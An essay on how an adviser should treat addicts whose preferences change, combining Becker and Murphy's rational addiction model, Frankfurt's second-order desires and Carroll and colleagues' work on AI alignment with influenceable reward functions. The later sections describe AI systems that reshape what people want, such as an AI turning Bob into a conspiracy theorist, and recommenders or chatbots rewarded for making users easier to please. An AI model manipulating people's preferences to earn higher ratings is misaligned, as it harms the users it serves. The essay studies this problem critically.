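Addicts are harder to advise than people who refuse heroin, because what addicts do often conflicts with what they say. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) treat what addicts do as the guide to their preferences. They claim that even strong addictions usually result from people looking ahead and maximising utility with stable preferences.

In their model, utility depends on current use of a drug and on a stock of past use, which grows with each dose and fades over time. A person is addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. For a harmful drug, a larger stock makes life worse but also makes the next dose more worth having. Here is a much simpler version with two situations:

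| | Uses the drug | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use it last time | 7 | 5 |
| Used it last time | 2 | −3 |

The same preferences can lead a person to refuse the drug before trying it and to keep using it once addicted. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.5. Before they have used the drug, abstaining for good is worth 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10. Continuing to use it once addicted is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so starting and carrying on is worth 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 9, and the person abstains. If they are already addicted, quitting is worth −3 + 0.5 × 10 = 2, which is less than the 4 from continuing, so they carry on.

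The addict in this example is much worse off than the newcomer but would be worse off still without the drug. Becker and Murphy give this answer to the objection that their theory implies addicts are happy. They write that many people take up drugs because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier if someone stopped them. On this view, an adviser should tell the newcomer the truth about the button, respect the newcomer's refusal, and leave the addict's button connected. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, states the matching rule that governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm users do to others.

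The theory predicts that addicts will respond to future prices. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found the earlier evidence for this very fragile, but its new test with cigarettes supported the prediction. Smokers cut down after a state had passed a tax increase but before it took effect. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead. It doesn't show that they are content with their smoking, because someone who longed to quit might also see a coming tax as a good moment to try.

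The verdict also depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, quitting would be worth −3 + 0.9 × 50 = 42 and carrying on would be worth only 20, so the addict would quit. Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether we should call someone rational who largely ignores the future. The adviser should respect heavy discounting if it is a preference, but perhaps not if it is a mistake. We can't tell which it is from an addict's behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

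Addicts often say that they would like to stop and then carry on. Skog (2012) begins a critical discussion of the theory with this observation in *Rationality, Irrationality, and Addiction*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) offers a way to take such statements seriously in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some desire. A person's will, in his terms, is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act.

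Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. He acts on the craving instead. According to Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt, the addict's will is not free because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who is content to act on his craving, and with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

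All three addicts might take the same dose at the same hour. Becker and Murphy would give them the same advice, but an adviser who followed Frankfurt would help the unwilling addict disconnect the button and might leave the willing one alone. The wanton has no view on the matter for the adviser to follow.

Second-order desires aren't infallible, though. Someone may want to be rid of a harmless desire only because their neighbours disapprove of it. A person who grew up on super-heroin might also be a willing addict all their life, and Frankfurt's test would then give the adviser no reason to interfere. And an adviser learns about second-order desires mainly from what people say. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change people's accounts of their own values.

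### Before or after the drug

If the button changes what people want, the adviser has to decide whether to give priority to the person's preferences from before the first dose or after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a model in which an AI's actions can change how a person rates those actions. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the idea beforehand but wants more conspiracy theories afterwards.

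We can put heroin in place of the conspiracy theories. Suppose that before the first dose the person rates a day on heroin at −100, that afterwards they rate it at +100, and that they always rate a day without it at 0. Whether three days on heroin are better than three days without depends on whose ratings count:

| Whose ratings count | Three days on heroin | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they are on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Press |
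| The person at the start | −300 | Don't press |
| The person at the end | 300 | Press |

Over a long enough period, the first rule rewards an adviser for making people easier to please, although it sounds fair because each day is judged by the person who lives through it. The third is more permissive still, because it would favour pressing even for a single day. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation algorithms that maximise clicks over time resemble the first rule, and that chatbots trained on people's judgements of finished answers resemble the third.

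Following the preferences a person has when the adviser arrives gives the right answer for someone who has never used heroin. But if the person is already addicted, under this rule the adviser should keep supplying the drug, even if the person later recovers and asks it to stop. The rule can also push people into lives they hate. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An adviser following his original ambition would keep urging him to pursue poetry while he was miserable.

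They compare eight rules and find problems with each. The most cautious rule allows an AI to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. An adviser who followed this rule would never press the button for a newcomer or take it away from an addict, because in each case the person objects. It would avoid making anyone an addict, but it could rarely help someone who already was one.

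In Carroll and colleagues' model, each version of a person can rate what happens but can't directly rate the change from one version to another. They suggest adding such ratings, which would be something like Frankfurt's second-order desires. An unwilling addict could then give a high rating to heroin and also to becoming someone who doesn't want it. That would give the adviser a reason to offer treatment, but a newcomer and a willing addict would still disagree about whether the change was good.

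Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule will turn out to be the correct one, but they aren't pessimistic, because people usually do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count. In a later paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) build on a similar idea. They propose that an AI assistant should aim to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on, rather than to satisfy preferences as such. A good assistant presumably wouldn't create a craving in order to satisfy it, even if that increased total preference satisfaction. It could also help an unwilling addict quit without first proving which of his desires was the real one.

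This seems the most practical answer for the first dose, where nearly everyone would agree on what a decent adviser should do. It is less helpful for a person who was raised on super-heroin, has never wanted anything else, and asks for more. People disagree about what a good assistant would do in that case, and a good doctor and a good shopkeeper might reasonably act differently.
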